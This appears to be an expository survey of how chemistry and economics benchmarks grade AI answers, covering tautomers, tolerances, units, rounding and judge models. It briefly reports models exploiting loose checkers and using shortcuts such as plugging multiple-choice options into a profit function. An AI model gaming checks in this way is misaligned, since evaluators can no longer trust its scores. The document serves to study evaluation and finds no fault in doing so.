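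Tautomers are structures that convert into each other when a hydrogen atom moves. 2-Hydroxypyridine and 2-pyridone do this so easily that a solution of either contains both. RDKit's ordinary canonical SMILES treats them as different molecules, whereas the standard InChI gives them the same identifier. InChI still separates acetone from its enol, the form in which a hydrogen has moved from carbon to oxygen. That is usually sensible, because acetone contains almost no enol. RDKit also has a tool that picks one tautomer to represent the whole group, but it would be unsuitable for a question about which tautomer reacts.

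Charge raises a similar problem. Textbooks often draw the amino acid glycine as a neutral molecule, but in water at neutral pH it mostly carries a positive charge at one end and a negative charge at the other. Both drawings show glycine, but their canonical strings differ. Many drugs come as salts, so one source may list the drug alone and another may include the chloride or sodium. Even one research team can need different rules for different questions. In Tan and colleagues' examples, the rule for counting carboxy groups accepts both the acid and its charged form, while the rule for detecting a carboxylic acid accepts only the uncharged form.

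Names are the hardest form to compare as text. For example, acetone, propanone and propan-2-one are all names for the same liquid. *Chem-R* (2025) reports exact-match scores for naming molecules from their SMILES. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1%, compared with 33% on the reverse task of writing the SMILES for a name. Naming may be harder, but exact matching also rejects correct names that differ from the reference, and the scores don't show how much each factor contributes to the gap. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 80% and 100% on four small sets of naming questions at its highest reasoning setting, when the molecules were in canonical SMILES. The molecules and models differ too much to compare the two papers' scores directly, but o3-mini's results show that near-zero scores aren't inevitable.

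A fairer check converts the name back into a structure and compares the structures. In *MolQuest*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this conversion when they built their answer key, using the PubChem database or OPSIN, a program that reads systematic names. The same conversion would work for a model's answers.

### Questions with many right answers

If a question asks for a molecule with the formula C₂H₆O, both ethanol (CCO) and dimethyl ether (COC) are correct. A checker that compares answers with a single reference would reject one of them, so it should count the atoms instead.

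*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 5,111 questions whose answers RDKit can compute from the molecular graph. Some ask for a molecule that meets several constraints, such as a certain number of rings and nitrogen atoms. The checker computes these properties for the model's proposed molecule. Each question of this type starts from a real molecule, so at least one answer exists, but the model's answer doesn't have to resemble that molecule. The best of the 38 models tested met the constraints 53.7% of the time.

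This kind of check is exact only for properties that follow from the graph. Bartmann and colleagues left out solubility, biological activity and reaction outcomes because no program can compute them exactly. They also warn that models can exploit the approximate checkers that other benchmarks use for such properties.

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, did use approximate checkers, because they wanted their model to learn practical tasks. They trained ether0, a model with 24 billion parameters, on 640,730 problems, with a different check for each type of task:

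| Task | What the checker tests |
|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | Exact match with the recorded product |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula | Atom counts, and whether the molecule is plausible |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | A trained model's prediction of solubility, plus limits on how far the molecule may change |
| Identify a natural product from its formula and facts about the organism | Similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference |
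| Propose a one-step synthesis | Whether the starting materials are on sale, and whether a trained model predicts the right product |

The similarity measure for natural products is the Tanimoto coefficient, which is the number of structural fragments two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If they share 28 fragments and each has six of its own, the coefficient is 28/40, or 0.7. Narayanan and colleagues chose this rule because the clues don't determine a single structure. Because a similarity threshold only loosens the match to the reference and doesn't test properties, it accepts molecules that are not the natural product and rejects any that fit the clues equally well but look unlike the reference.

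Chemists can usually make a molecule in several ways, so a synthesis question rarely has only one answer. *BioMedGPT-Mol* (2025) describes the task as "inherently one-to-many", but its training rewards a plan as correct only if it agrees with the solutions in a benchmark called RetroBench. A workable route that isn't in the benchmark would earn no credit for correctness.

The checker for ether0 can accept new routes, but it depends on the Molecular Transformer, a model that predicts what a reaction will produce. On the reaction-prediction test that Narayanan and colleagues used for ether0, the Transformer was right 64.1% of the time. It may do better on the synthesis task, because the target molecules came from applying well-established reactions to purchasable fragments. The checker can still reject a route that works or accept one that would fail in the laboratory. *Single-step Retrosynthesis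 via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026), which relies on a similar check, acknowledges that the check is a substitute for experiment and that the reward doesn't explicitly consider the cost of materials, catalysts, reaction conditions or yield. Checking whether each step of a longer route makes chemical sense is a separate problem.

A check can give the same result every time and still test the wrong thing. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) uses a QED score of at least 0.9 as an example of a condition that a program can verify. QED is a formula for how drug-like a molecule is, and a molecule can reach 0.9 without being a useful drug.

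Property checks can also be too weak to replace a structure match. In MolQuest, models have to identify 530 molecules from real laboratory data, and the main score requires the same canonical SMILES as the published structure. Han and colleagues separately checked the molecular formula. Gemini 3 Pro got the full structure right in 48.3% of cases and the formula right in 93.6%, though the second figure apparently counts only the 97% of its answers that RDKit could read. A formula check alone would therefore have accepted a wrong structure in about 42% of all cases, because the answer had the right atoms in the wrong arrangement.

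Other questions require every right answer. In *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a materials science benchmark, a few problems have two valid solutions, such as two compositions that meet the same condition. A response counts as correct only if it gives both.

### Units and scales

For quantities, the first step is to convert both answers to the same unit, which software does well. In tests on a medical physics benchmark, the grader in *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) accepted the correct value in an equivalent unit in all 7,334 trials and rejected it with an incompatible unit in all 8,234. Some units need special treatment. The gray and the sievert both reduce to joules per kilogram, but the grader treats them as different quantities because the gray measures absorbed energy and the sievert adjusts for biological harm.

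The next step is to decide how large a difference to allow. Most checkers use a percentage, which can give badly wrong results when zero on the scale doesn't mean none of the quantity, as with Celsius. A 5% tolerance around 25 °C accepts answers from 23.75 to 26.25 °C if the checker compares them in Celsius, but from about 10 to 40 °C if it compares them in kelvin, because 25 °C is 298.15 K.

A percentage tolerance can hide serious errors in temperatures. Water with one mole of dissolved particles per kilogram freezes at about −1.86 °C. An answer of +1.86 °C has the wrong sign and implies that dissolving something in water raises its freezing point. In kelvin, the two answers differ by only 1.4%, so a 5% tolerance would accept the mistake. A small fixed tolerance in degrees would avoid the problem.

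The pH scale is difficult for a different reason. A solution with equal amounts of acetic acid and acetate has a pH of about 4.74, and a 5% tolerance accepts an answer of 4.97. But pH is a logarithm, so the corresponding hydrogen-ion concentrations are much further apart:

$$\frac{10^{-4.74}}{10^{-4.97}} = 10^{0.23} \approx 1.7$$

A solver would get 4.97 by assuming 1.7 times as much acetate as acid, which is a chemical mistake. If the question had asked for the hydrogen ion concentration, the answer would have been 41% too low and the checker would have rejected it. A 5% tolerance on pH also becomes looser as the pH rises, and at pH 10 it allows the concentration to be wrong by a factor of 3.2. A fixed tolerance of 0.02 pH units would allow an error of about 5% in the concentration at any pH.

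How to treat sign conventions has to be decided for each question. Ran and colleagues store more than one accepted value when a sign or convention could legitimately differ. This is safer than ignoring signs, which would also have meant accepting the error about freezing points.

### Constants and rounding

A tolerance can also be too strict. The gas constant is 8.314 J/(mol·K) to four digits, but many textbooks use 8.31. Using 8.31 shifts any result proportional to the constant by 0.05%, nearly 500 times a tolerance of one in a million. Even a solver who used the more precise value, 8.314463, would fail against a reference based on 8.314, because the two differ by 56 parts in a million.

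Small differences can also grow during a calculation. The equilibrium constant $K$ of a reaction depends exponentially on its standard free energy change $\Delta G^\circ$:

$$K = e^{-\Delta G^\circ/RT}$$

For a standard free energy change of −34.2 kJ/mol at 25 °C, the exponent in $K = e^{-\Delta G^\circ/RT}$ is 13.797 and the equilibrium constant $K$ is about 982,000. Using 8.31 instead of 8.314 for the gas constant $R$ raises $K$ by 0.7%, more than ten times the percentage difference in $R$. Rounding the exponent to 14 raises $K$ by 23%. A reasonable tolerance therefore depends on the formula as well as the precision of the data.

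Nusrat set tolerances by measuring this effect in medical physics rather than chemistry. The method was to take 300 questions of each type, change their decimal inputs at random by up to 0.05%, and record the largest change in each answer over 20 trials. The tolerance was the tightest of five options, from 0.2% to 5%, that covered the change in 99% of the questions plus the rounding of the final answer. This gave 1% for most tasks, but Nusrat widened the tolerance to 2% for one task because solvers had to calculate and round distances along the way.

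Nusrat also measured how often the tolerances let errors through, by programming 97 mistakes that a physicist might make. When a mistake typically moved the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader rejected it in 71% to 100% of cases. When the typical effect was smaller than the tolerance, the grader rejected it in at most 48% of cases. In the most difficult calibration task, the grader never rejected an answer for leaving out either of two small correction factors.

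Ran and colleagues defend their 5% tolerance for environmental science by regrading the same answers with other tolerances. They describe 5% as a plateau, meaning that the exact choice makes little difference to the scores. That is reassuring about the scores, but it doesn't show that mistakes within 5% are harmless.

Significant figures cause further disagreements. When solvers can calculate an answer directly from numbers printed in a figure, *MaterialFigBENCH* marks it incorrect if it has the wrong number of significant digits. Some models gave fewer digits than the figure supported, possibly because a rougher answer is more likely to look right. Under this rule, the 26.32 torr in the ethanol question could count as wrong.

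### What QCBench found with two checkers

*QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of checker matters in chemistry. The benchmark has 350 calculation problems from seven fields, and more than half of the problems are in physical chemistry. The team took 250 problems from earlier benchmarks and the rest from textbooks.

Two checkers graded 24 models. The "strict" checker is xVerify, a small model-based checker whose accuracy on chemistry is a separate question. The tolerance-based checker is a program with two modes. Its basic mode accepts a relative difference of up to one in a million. Its default mode, which produced the main scores, also compares the number of decimal places in the answer and the reference.

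| Model | Tolerance-based checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.8% | 45.7% |
| Grok-4 | 43.3% | 46.1% |
| o4-mini | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.2% | 17.5% |

The differences are only a few points, but the models' scores are so close that the ranking changes. Under the strict checker, Grok-4 overtakes o3 for first place, and o4-mini drops from fourth to tenth, although its score falls by only half a point.

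Changing the tolerance makes a much larger difference. Xie and colleagues regraded the raw numerical answers while gradually relaxing the allowed relative error. Grok-3's score rose from about 38% at the strictest setting to 68% at the loosest, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from about 17% to 43%. Llama, one of the weakest models, therefore scored about as well at the loosest setting as the best models did at the strictest. The order of the models stayed fairly stable, so a loose tolerance distorts a ranking less than it distorts a claim such as "this model solves 68% of chemistry problems".

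#### Self-correction or rounding?

Several strong models scored higher with the strict checker than with the tolerance-based one. Xie and colleagues suggest this gap is evidence of self-correction, in which the models retrace their steps and fix errors when asked to verify their work. But the procedure they describe never asks a model to do this. The model writes a solution, and the checkers grade the finished text. If the model corrected a mistake while writing, both checkers would grade the corrected answer.

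Their main example doesn't involve self-correction either, because Grok-4 didn't change its answer. On a question about the free energy and dissociation constant of a pair of bound proteins, Grok-4 answered −34.2 and the reference was 34.2. The tolerance-based checker rejected the answer and xVerify accepted it. xVerify may also have been wrong. Separating two tightly bound proteins has a positive standard free energy change, and binding them has an equally large negative one. So either the question was about separation and xVerify accepted a wrong answer, or it was about binding and the reference has the wrong sign.

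A simpler explanation is that the checkers apply different standards for equality, and that much of the difference is in how they treat rounding. xVerify can accept an answer that the tolerance-based checker rejects because of a different last digit or an extra decimal place. Strong models would benefit most, because more of their rejected answers would be correct apart from the rounding.

Rounding doesn't explain everything, as the example with the minus sign shows. Gemma 3 also answered 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴ when the reference was 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷. Xie and colleagues note that the difference looks small because both numbers are tiny, but the answer is about a thousand times too large, as if someone had confused grams with kilograms. A checker would accept this answer if it measured the absolute difference but reject it if it measured the relative difference. Errors like this could explain why some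 weaker models do better with the tolerance-based checker, so their better results needn't mean that their reasoning fails under closer examination.

The scores don't fit the self-correction theory very well. o3, the best model under the tolerance-based checker, scores a point lower under the strict one. In a separate experiment on sampling settings, o4-mini, also a reasoning model, scored 51.7% with the tolerance-based checker and 46.0% with the strict one. Reading a sample of responses on which the checkers disagree would show how many disagreements come from rounding, signs or scale.

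### How much a 10% tolerance lets through

Baranwal and Vyas (2026), in *ChemPro*, use a much wider tolerance. Their benchmark has 4,100 questions, many from Indian school textbooks and entrance exams, and includes both multiple-choice and numerical problems. They score the numerical problems once by exact match and once with a tolerance of 10% of the average of the two values. An answer $\hat{y}$ matches the reference $y$ if

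$$|\hat{y} - y| \le 0.1 \times \frac{|y| + |\hat{y}|}{2}$$

Some benchmarks are looser still. The grading code for *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a nuclear science benchmark, allows a 15% error. The table shows which answers would pass under these tolerances for an ordinary quantity and for the pH of 4.74.

| Tolerance | Accepted when the reference is 100 | Largest error in hydrogen-ion concentration when the reference is pH 4.74 |
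|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.9999 to 100.0001 | 0.001% |
| 1% | 99 to 101 | factor of 1.1 |
| 5% | 95 to 105 | factor of 1.7 |
| 10% of the average | 90.5 to 110.5 | factor of 3.2 |
| 15% | 85 to 115 | factor of 5.1 |

Baranwal and Vyas say the tolerance-based score reflects conceptual understanding, while the exact score reflects precise calculation. But some conceptual mistakes change the answer by less than 10%. A mole of ideal gas at atmospheric pressure occupies 22.4 litres at 0 °C and 24.5 litres at 25 °C. A student who used the first figure for a gas at 25 °C would have misunderstood the problem, but the checker would still accept the answer. It would also accept 11 as the number of hydrogen atoms in a molecule that has 10.

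The exact-match score is useful because the questions specify whether to round to an integer or to two decimal places. A solver who carries extra digits through the calculation can round at the end and match the reference. The rounding instruction doesn't help when using a different value for a constant changes the last digit, so the question would also need to give the constant's value.

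## When two economics answers count as the same

Economics questions fall into three broad kinds. Some require a calculation in a stated model, such as a firm's profit at given prices. Others require a formula derived from a model, or only the direction of an effect, such as whether demand rises with income. The rest are about what happened in the world, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduced employment.

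A program can check a calculation if the question and the checker use the same conventions. To check a formula, it also needs the conditions under which the formula holds. For claims about the world, the reference answer is usually one publication's finding, so a match shows only that the response agrees with that publication.

### Calculations and their conventions

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose a price rises from 10 to 12 and sales fall from 100 to 80. Both changes are 20% of the starting values, so the elasticity is −1. The midpoint formula, common in introductory courses, divides each change by the average of the old and new values and gives −1.22. Dividing by the new values gives −1.5. Many economists also drop the minus sign, so the same data can produce six different answers.

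A checker could ignore the sign for this kind of elasticity, but not for cross-price elasticity, which measures how the price of one good affects sales of another. A cross-price elasticity of 0.5 means the goods are substitutes, like butter and margarine, while −0.5 means people use them together.

In a model of a whole economy, only relative prices matter, because doubling every price and every income doesn't change what anyone buys. Economists therefore choose one good, the numeraire, and set its price to 1. If bread costs twice as much as cloth, the prices (2, 1) and (1, 0.5) describe the same equilibrium, as do (2/3, 1/3), which are scaled to add up to 1. Unless the question names the numeraire, the checker should compare price ratios.

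Compounding conventions are harder to detect. A checker can convert torr to atmospheres because the unit is written next to the number, but a final balance doesn't show how often the bank added interest. At 6% a year, a deposit of 1,000 grows in ten years to 1,790.85 with annual compounding and to 1,819.40 with monthly compounding. The difference is 1.6%, and after 30 years it is 4.9%. A 5% tolerance would therefore accept the annual figure even after 30 years, when the question specified monthly compounding.

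Different modelling assumptions produce answers that cannot be converted into one another. In the earlier example of two firms selling an identical product, suppose each unit costs 10 to make and the market price is 100 minus the total quantity sold. The price is 10 if the firms compete by setting prices, 40 if they choose quantities at the same time, 32.50 if one firm commits to its quantity first, and 55 if they collude.

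### Problems written by a program

Question writers can avoid much of this ambiguity, and get around the shortage of economics questions in textbook collections, by generating the problems themselves. For *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) divided microeconomics into 58 topics, such as consumer surplus and returns to scale, and wrote question templates with blanks for the numbers. GPT-4o rewrote the templates for other settings, such as medicine or sport, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. A program then filled in random numbers and computed the answers. In a spot check of 500 templates per topic, the researchers judged 99.88% valid.

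Generating questions from templates avoids scanning errors and misprints, but a mistake in a template, or in the program that solves it, would recur in every question made from that template.

In one published example, the correct answer depends on a detail of the question's wording. A wallet maker decides how much capital to add today to sell more wallets tomorrow, and the reference answer is 0.44. This is correct if the maker pays for the expansion today and multiplies tomorrow's revenue by a discount factor of 0.37. If the maker paid tomorrow instead, the discount would apply equally to cost and revenue, so it would not affect the decision, and the answer would be about 1.09. The question applies the discount only to "future revenues", which supports 0.44. A solver who overlooked those two words would probably choose 1.1, one of the wrong options.

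Multiple-choice options also let models avoid the reasoning a question was meant to test. Raman and colleagues wanted to test whether models could find the profit-maximising choice by calculus. In every correct response the team spot-checked, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead put each option into the profit function and picked the one with the highest profit. When GPT-4o had to finish reasoning before it was shown the options, its score fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, barely above guessing. When models had to supply their own number, none of those tested scored above 10%, though the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1-preview, was not among them.

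These models are now old, and current ones would do much better. But any model that is given the options can still use the shortcut, and a checker that reads only the chosen letter can't detect it.

The most natural reading of Raman and colleagues' rule is that an answer without options had to be a number within 2% of the reference. The number also had to be closer to the reference than to any wrong option, which helps when a common mistake gives a value near the reference.

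### Formulas and the conditions they need

A formula can be correct for some values and wrong for others. Suppose a consumer has income $m$ to spend on two goods, $x$ at price $p$ and $y$ at price 1, and gets utility (a measure of satisfaction) of $2\sqrt{x} + y$.

A little more $y$ adds 1 unit of utility per unit of money. A little more $x$ adds $1/\sqrt{x}$ of utility per unit of the good, or $1/(p\sqrt{x})$ per unit of money. The consumer buys $x$ until the two are equal, which happens at $x = 1/p^2$. That quantity costs $p \times 1/p^2 = 1/p$. A consumer with less income than this can't afford it, and does best to spend everything on $x$. The full answer is

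$$x = \begin{cases} 1/p^2 & \text{if } m \ge 1/p \\ m/p & \text{if } m < 1/p \end{cases}$$

A solver who forgets the budget will answer "$1/p^2$". A checker can compare two formulas by substituting numbers and seeing whether the results agree:

| Price and income | Correct demand | Value of $1/p^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 2$, $m = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $p = 0.5$, $m = 1$ | 2 | 4 |

The incomplete answer passes the first test and fails the second, where buying four units would cost twice the consumer's income. If the checker tries only whole numbers from 1 upwards, the answer always passes, because $1/p$ is then never more than 1 and $m$ is never less than 1. If the checker instead draws both numbers uniformly at random from between 0 and 10, only 5.6% of the draws fall where the formula is wrong, so five draws would all miss that region 75% of the time, and 20 draws would miss it 32% of the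 time. A better checker would test points on both sides of $m = 1/p$, but it can do so only if the answer key records the condition.

If the key contains only $1/p^2$, a checker that happens to test a low income will make the opposite error and reject the complete answer.

Substituting numbers works well for answers that are equivalent but written differently. The full demand can be written in one line as $\min(1/p^2,\ m/p)$, which is correct for every price and income. A numerical test would accept this as matching the two-case reference answer, although a string comparison would reject it.

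Questions about whether a quantity rises or falls depend on the same conditions. If income rises slightly, demand for $x$ stays the same when $m$ is above $1/p$ and rises when it is below. The price elasticity is −2 in the first range and −1 in the second. A random guess among "up", "down" and "no change" is also right a third of the time. Formal proof software can check an argument about elasticity step by step, and it would accept the conclusion only if the condition were stated.

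A correct formula can also come from solving the wrong problem. Marshallian demand is what a consumer buys with a fixed income, while Hicksian demand is the cheapest bundle that reaches a fixed level of utility. Raman and colleagues found that 51.2% of GPT-4o's wrong answers for Hicksian demand gave the Marshallian demand instead. With the utility function above, the checker would often miss this mistake, because both kinds of demand for $x$ are $1/p^2$ as long as the consumer buys some $y$. A question meant to detect the confusion needs a utility function for which the two formulas differ.

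### The Graduate Economic Reasoning Benchmark

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested models on the 60 graduate microeconomics problems in the Graduate Economic Reasoning Benchmark, which cover topics such as consumer choice, monopoly, bargaining and signalling. Akimitsu chose the subject partly because the solver must work out which situation applies, for instance whether a budget limit binds, before doing any arithmetic. Each problem has a worked solution and a single answer, which may be a number, a set of numbers, a category or a formula.

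Each problem had one version with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, and one without. Akimitsu presented both versions with and without a request for an explanation. Thirty-eight models answered each of the four combinations five times, producing 45,402 scorable responses. A fixed rule graded the roughly one-sixth with short, easily matched answers. xAI's Grok 4.3, which was given the reference answer and the worked solution, graded the rest.

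The table shows the results when Akimitsu asked for an explanation:

| | Final answer marked correct | Reasoning marked correct | Answer follows from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the irrelevant passage | 62.2% | 57.9% | 85.9% |
| With the irrelevant passage | 49.1% | 45.9% | 84.6% |

Across all conditions, the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The last column hardly changed, so a checker that tested only for internal consistency would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

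This result depends on every passage being irrelevant. In economics, a stray remark about a rival's capacity can suggest a different model of competition. If a few passages did change the problem, some of the drop in accuracy would come from correct answers to the changed problem. Akimitsu withholds the problems to keep them out of training data, so researchers have to request them to check for this.

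#### Right answers and right reasoning

In the table, 4.3% of responses have the right answer but fail on reasoning. Missing explanations, rather than bad reasoning, could account for all of them. Akimitsu counted a response with no explanation as a failure of reasoning, and 6.8% of the responses without the passage had none. GPT-5.5, for example, often reasoned in a hidden channel and returned only a word or a number.

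The true share of lucky answers could be higher than 4.3%. The gap is a net figure, so a response with sound reasoning and a slip in the last line cancels out one with bad reasoning and a correct answer. Grok also had to decide whether the reasoning followed a path equivalent to the worked solution, so it may have rejected some valid but unusual derivations.

#### What two judges can agree on

Akimitsu had a second model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, regrade a sample of the responses. Both models graded the final answer in 2,634 cases and agreed on 97.6% of them. The estimated effect of the irrelevant passage was almost the same with either model's grades.

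In 56 of the 62 disagreements, Gemini accepted an answer that Grok had rejected. Random errors would have split more evenly, so the two models probably apply different standards for when answers are equivalent. Assuming the verdicts they shared were all correct, Grok wrongly rejected 3.6% of the correct answers if Gemini was right in every dispute, and Gemini wrongly accepted 4.9% of the wrong answers if Grok was right in every dispute.

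Agreement between the two judges doesn't prove that their shared verdicts were correct, because both worked from the same reference answer and solution. If a key gave demand as $1/p^2$ without the condition, both would probably accept the incomplete answer. On the hardest problem, models gave the reference answer in only 0.3% of attempts, even without the irrelevant passage. The problem may just be difficult, or its key may be wrong. Adding a third judge with the same key wouldn't settle this, but an economist could by solving the problem without seeing the key.

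### Figures quoted from reports

Questions about the world seem easiest to check when the answer is a published figure. *AfriEconQA* (Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,138 questions on 204 World Bank reports about African economies. Llama 3.3 wrote the questions and answers, and had to quote a passage from the report to support each answer. Three people compared 200 of the answers with the reports. At least two of them agreed on 198 answers, and judged 189 of those correct. They checked whether the report supported the answer, not whether the World Bank's figure was right.

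STEER-ME can use one numerical rule because its programs compute the answers. The answers in AfriEconQA range from a percentage to a sentence about economic policy, so Ajayi and colleagues grade them by type, and each rule has its own weakness:

| Question type | Main rule | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Within 1% of the reference, if numerical | Accepts a nearby figure for something else |
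| Multiple choice | Same option letter | Accepts lucky guesses |
| List | Number of items that match | Rejects items in different words |
| Explanation | Overlap in wording | Accepts a reversed claim |
| Comparison | Within 1% for numbers, overlap in wording otherwise | Either of the errors for facts and explanations |

Word overlap is the weakest of these rules. If the reference is "Higher oil prices raised inflation", the incorrect response "Higher oil prices lowered inflation" shares four of its five words and scores 0.8 out of 1 on the usual measure, while the correct response "Inflation rose as oil became dearer" scores 0.36. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also use a model-based checker, which they instruct to treat the reference as the truth. It gives at most 3 points out of 10 to an answer that contradicts the reference.

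The 1% tolerance for numbers looks strict, but three responses that Ajayi and colleagues list as errors suggest otherwise:

| Question | Reference | Response | Relative difference | Source of the response's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia's inflation rate in 2024 | 5.6% | 5.5% | 1.8% | An average, not the December rate |
| Ghana's projected poverty rate in 2025 | 53.3% | 53.8% | 0.9% | A planning target |
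| Malawi's loss of GDP in 2050 if climate policy doesn't change | 15.8% | 15.7% | 0.6% | A different climate scenario |

Under the stated rule, the figures for Ghana and Malawi would both pass, although they measure the wrong thing. The figure for Somalia would fail. But the question could refer to either the December rate or the average for the year, so that figure is defensible if inflation did average 5.5% in 2024, as stated in the response.

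A tolerance makes sense for a calculation, where rounding errors build up. Copying a figure from a report adds no such errors, so the checker could require an exact match to the published figure. The checker would still have to use the edition of the report that the question refers to, because later editions revise the figures.

### Causal findings

Tables of statistics don't show cause and effect, so a benchmark has to rely on research papers. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,490 findings extracted from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a treatment, such as a higher minimum wage, an outcome, such as employment, and a description of the setting in up to 100 words. The effect of the treatment on the outcome is labelled positive, negative, none (no statistically significant effect) or mixed.

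GPT-5 mini read each paper three times. Lee and colleagues kept a treatment and outcome if they appeared in at least two readings, and took the majority label. The label had to follow the paper's preferred specification, the version of the statistical analysis that its authors treat as their main result. Three other models scored the findings for quality, and Lee and colleagues dropped the weakest 27.3%.

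Three economics professors, two of whom co-authored the benchmark, reviewed 206 findings and approved 86.6% of those that had survived the filter. This figure doesn't measure label accuracy, because approval also depended on other criteria, such as whether the finding was central to the paper. For the label alone, 97.6% of the 206 findings scored at least 2 out of 3.

#### The same treatment with a different sign

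Lee and colleagues also matched 415 pairs of findings from different studies with comparable treatments and outcomes. The labels differed in 124 pairs (30%), and in 50 of those one study found a positive effect and the other a negative one. A finding from one setting can therefore mislead about another. On the 124 pairs, 19 models averaged 55.8% when they saw only the setting in question, and 44.3% when they also saw the other study's finding. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the rest, scoring 80.6% when it also saw the other finding.

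Not every difference in sign comes from the setting. Two studies may define employment differently or use different methods, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

The label also depends on sample size. Suppose a study estimates an effect of 2 with a standard error of 0.8. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so it is significant and the label is "positive". A study with a quarter of the data would have a standard error of about 1.6. If it found the same effect, the estimate would be only 1.25 standard errors from zero, and the label would be "none". A solver who knows only the country, the period and the policy can't tell which label to expect. This may be one reason why the models matched only 19% of the "none" labels.

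#### How economists did

The three professors later answered questions from the benchmark themselves, ten for each task. The table compares them with the average of 12 commercial models on the same questions:

| Task | Economists | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a finding in economics | 35.6% | 55.8% |
| Predict a finding in finance | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Predict a finding, given a related study's result | 70.0% | 68.9% |
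| The same, where the two studies' labels differ | 47.2% | 36.3% |
| Predict a finding, given a false result for the related study | 23.3% | 50.3% |

On the basic task, the economists reproduced 15 of 30 labels across economics and finance. The sample is tiny, and many of the questions were outside their own fields.

Five of the ten questions were the same for all three economists. On those, their agreement with one another was 73.3% but their accuracy was 46.7%, so on some questions they must have agreed on an answer other than the label. The chemists who tested ChemExplain nearly always gave the paper's answer the most votes. The chemists could reason from a drawing of the molecule, while the economists had to predict the result of a data analysis they hadn't seen.

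#### A correct answer or one study's finding?

If the extraction worked, an EconCausal label correctly records what one study reported, and Lee and colleagues carefully describe their benchmark this way. But in their prompt they ask for "the most likely sign of the causal effect", which is a different question. An economist who weighed twenty studies of the minimum wage might give a better answer to that question than the label, yet be marked wrong because the label came from a twenty-first study that found something else. The label would stay the same even if later research overturned that study.

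The distinction also changes what counts as a good method. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the title, the journal and an author of the source paper for 53 of 68 findings. Lee and colleagues found no reliable link between this recall and accuracy. Still, remembering a paper is the best way to find out what it reported, though it is much weaker evidence of what the policy did.

A benchmark could remove the ambiguity by naming the study in the question. If it is meant to test judgement about the effect itself, the label should come from a review of many studies, and the answer key should accept "the evidence is divided".

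## Checking the steps of a derivation or calculation

A student has to work out how much water 2 g of hydrogen and 16 g of oxygen can form. The student adds the two masses and answers 18 g, which is correct. With only 8 g of oxygen, the same method gives 10 g, but the correct answer is 9 g.

Hydrogen and oxygen combine in a mass ratio of about 1 to 8. In the first case, 16 g of oxygen reacts with all 2 g of hydrogen and nothing is left over. In the second, 8 g of oxygen reacts with only 1 g of hydrogen, leaving the other gram unreacted. The student's method works only when nothing is left over. A checker that compares only final answers would accept the 18 g and miss the error in the method.

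Asking the question again with different numbers would expose the mistake, and it takes little work if a program generates the questions. But it doesn't show which step went wrong, and it doesn't work for a question that has only one version.

Long derivations leave more room for mistakes. If each of ten steps is right 97% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

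$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$$

With twenty steps it falls to 54%. Real errors are often not independent. *ScienceArena* (2026), which tests models on science olympiads, describes how a physics response that starts from a wrong principle becomes "a plausible derivation of the wrong problem". Every later step may follow correctly from the one before it.

Errors in checking add up in the same way. A program that wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps would flag an error in 26% of correct ten-step derivations.

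Developers check steps mainly by comparing them with a worked solution, testing them against chemical rules, having a model score them, or translating them into code or formal logic.

### What a check of the final answer misses

Nusrat tested 180 combinations of programmed mistake and difficulty level in medical physics. In 26 of them, the mistake typically changed the answer by less than the tolerance, and the grader missed it more than half the time. These results describe what the grader can detect, not how often models make these mistakes.

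Two mistakes can also cancel out. GPT-6 Luna, one of the 12 models in the study, made two errors when calibrating a radiation beam, and they offset each other closely enough for the answer to pass.

The number of errors a check misses depends on its tolerance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted a distance correction in 19 of 20 treatment calculations, which made the answers 3.0% to 6.5% too high. Nusrat's 1% tolerance caught these errors, but the 5% tolerance that Ran and colleagues used in environmental science would have missed some of them.

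### Comparing the steps with a worked solution

If the answer key contains a full solution, a person or a model can compare the response with it. *ChemInsight* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, uses a language model as a judge to make this comparison on short-answer questions that take several steps. The judge gives full credit to a response that is complete, accurate and consistent with the reference, and partial credit to one that shows limited understanding. Each tested model answers eight times, and its score is the average.

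The weakness of this method is that a good response may take a different route from the reference. A worked solution to the water problem would probably convert both masses to moles and find which substance runs out first. A solver who knows that oxygen runs out first could instead divide its mass, 8 g, by 8/9, the fraction of water's mass that is oxygen, to get 9 g. These steps are sound but look nothing like the reference. In economics, a solver can derive a consumer's demand with Lagrange multipliers or by substituting the budget constraint into the utility function. The judge in the Graduate Economic Reasoning Benchmark had to decide whether such paths were equivalent, and may have rejected some valid ones.

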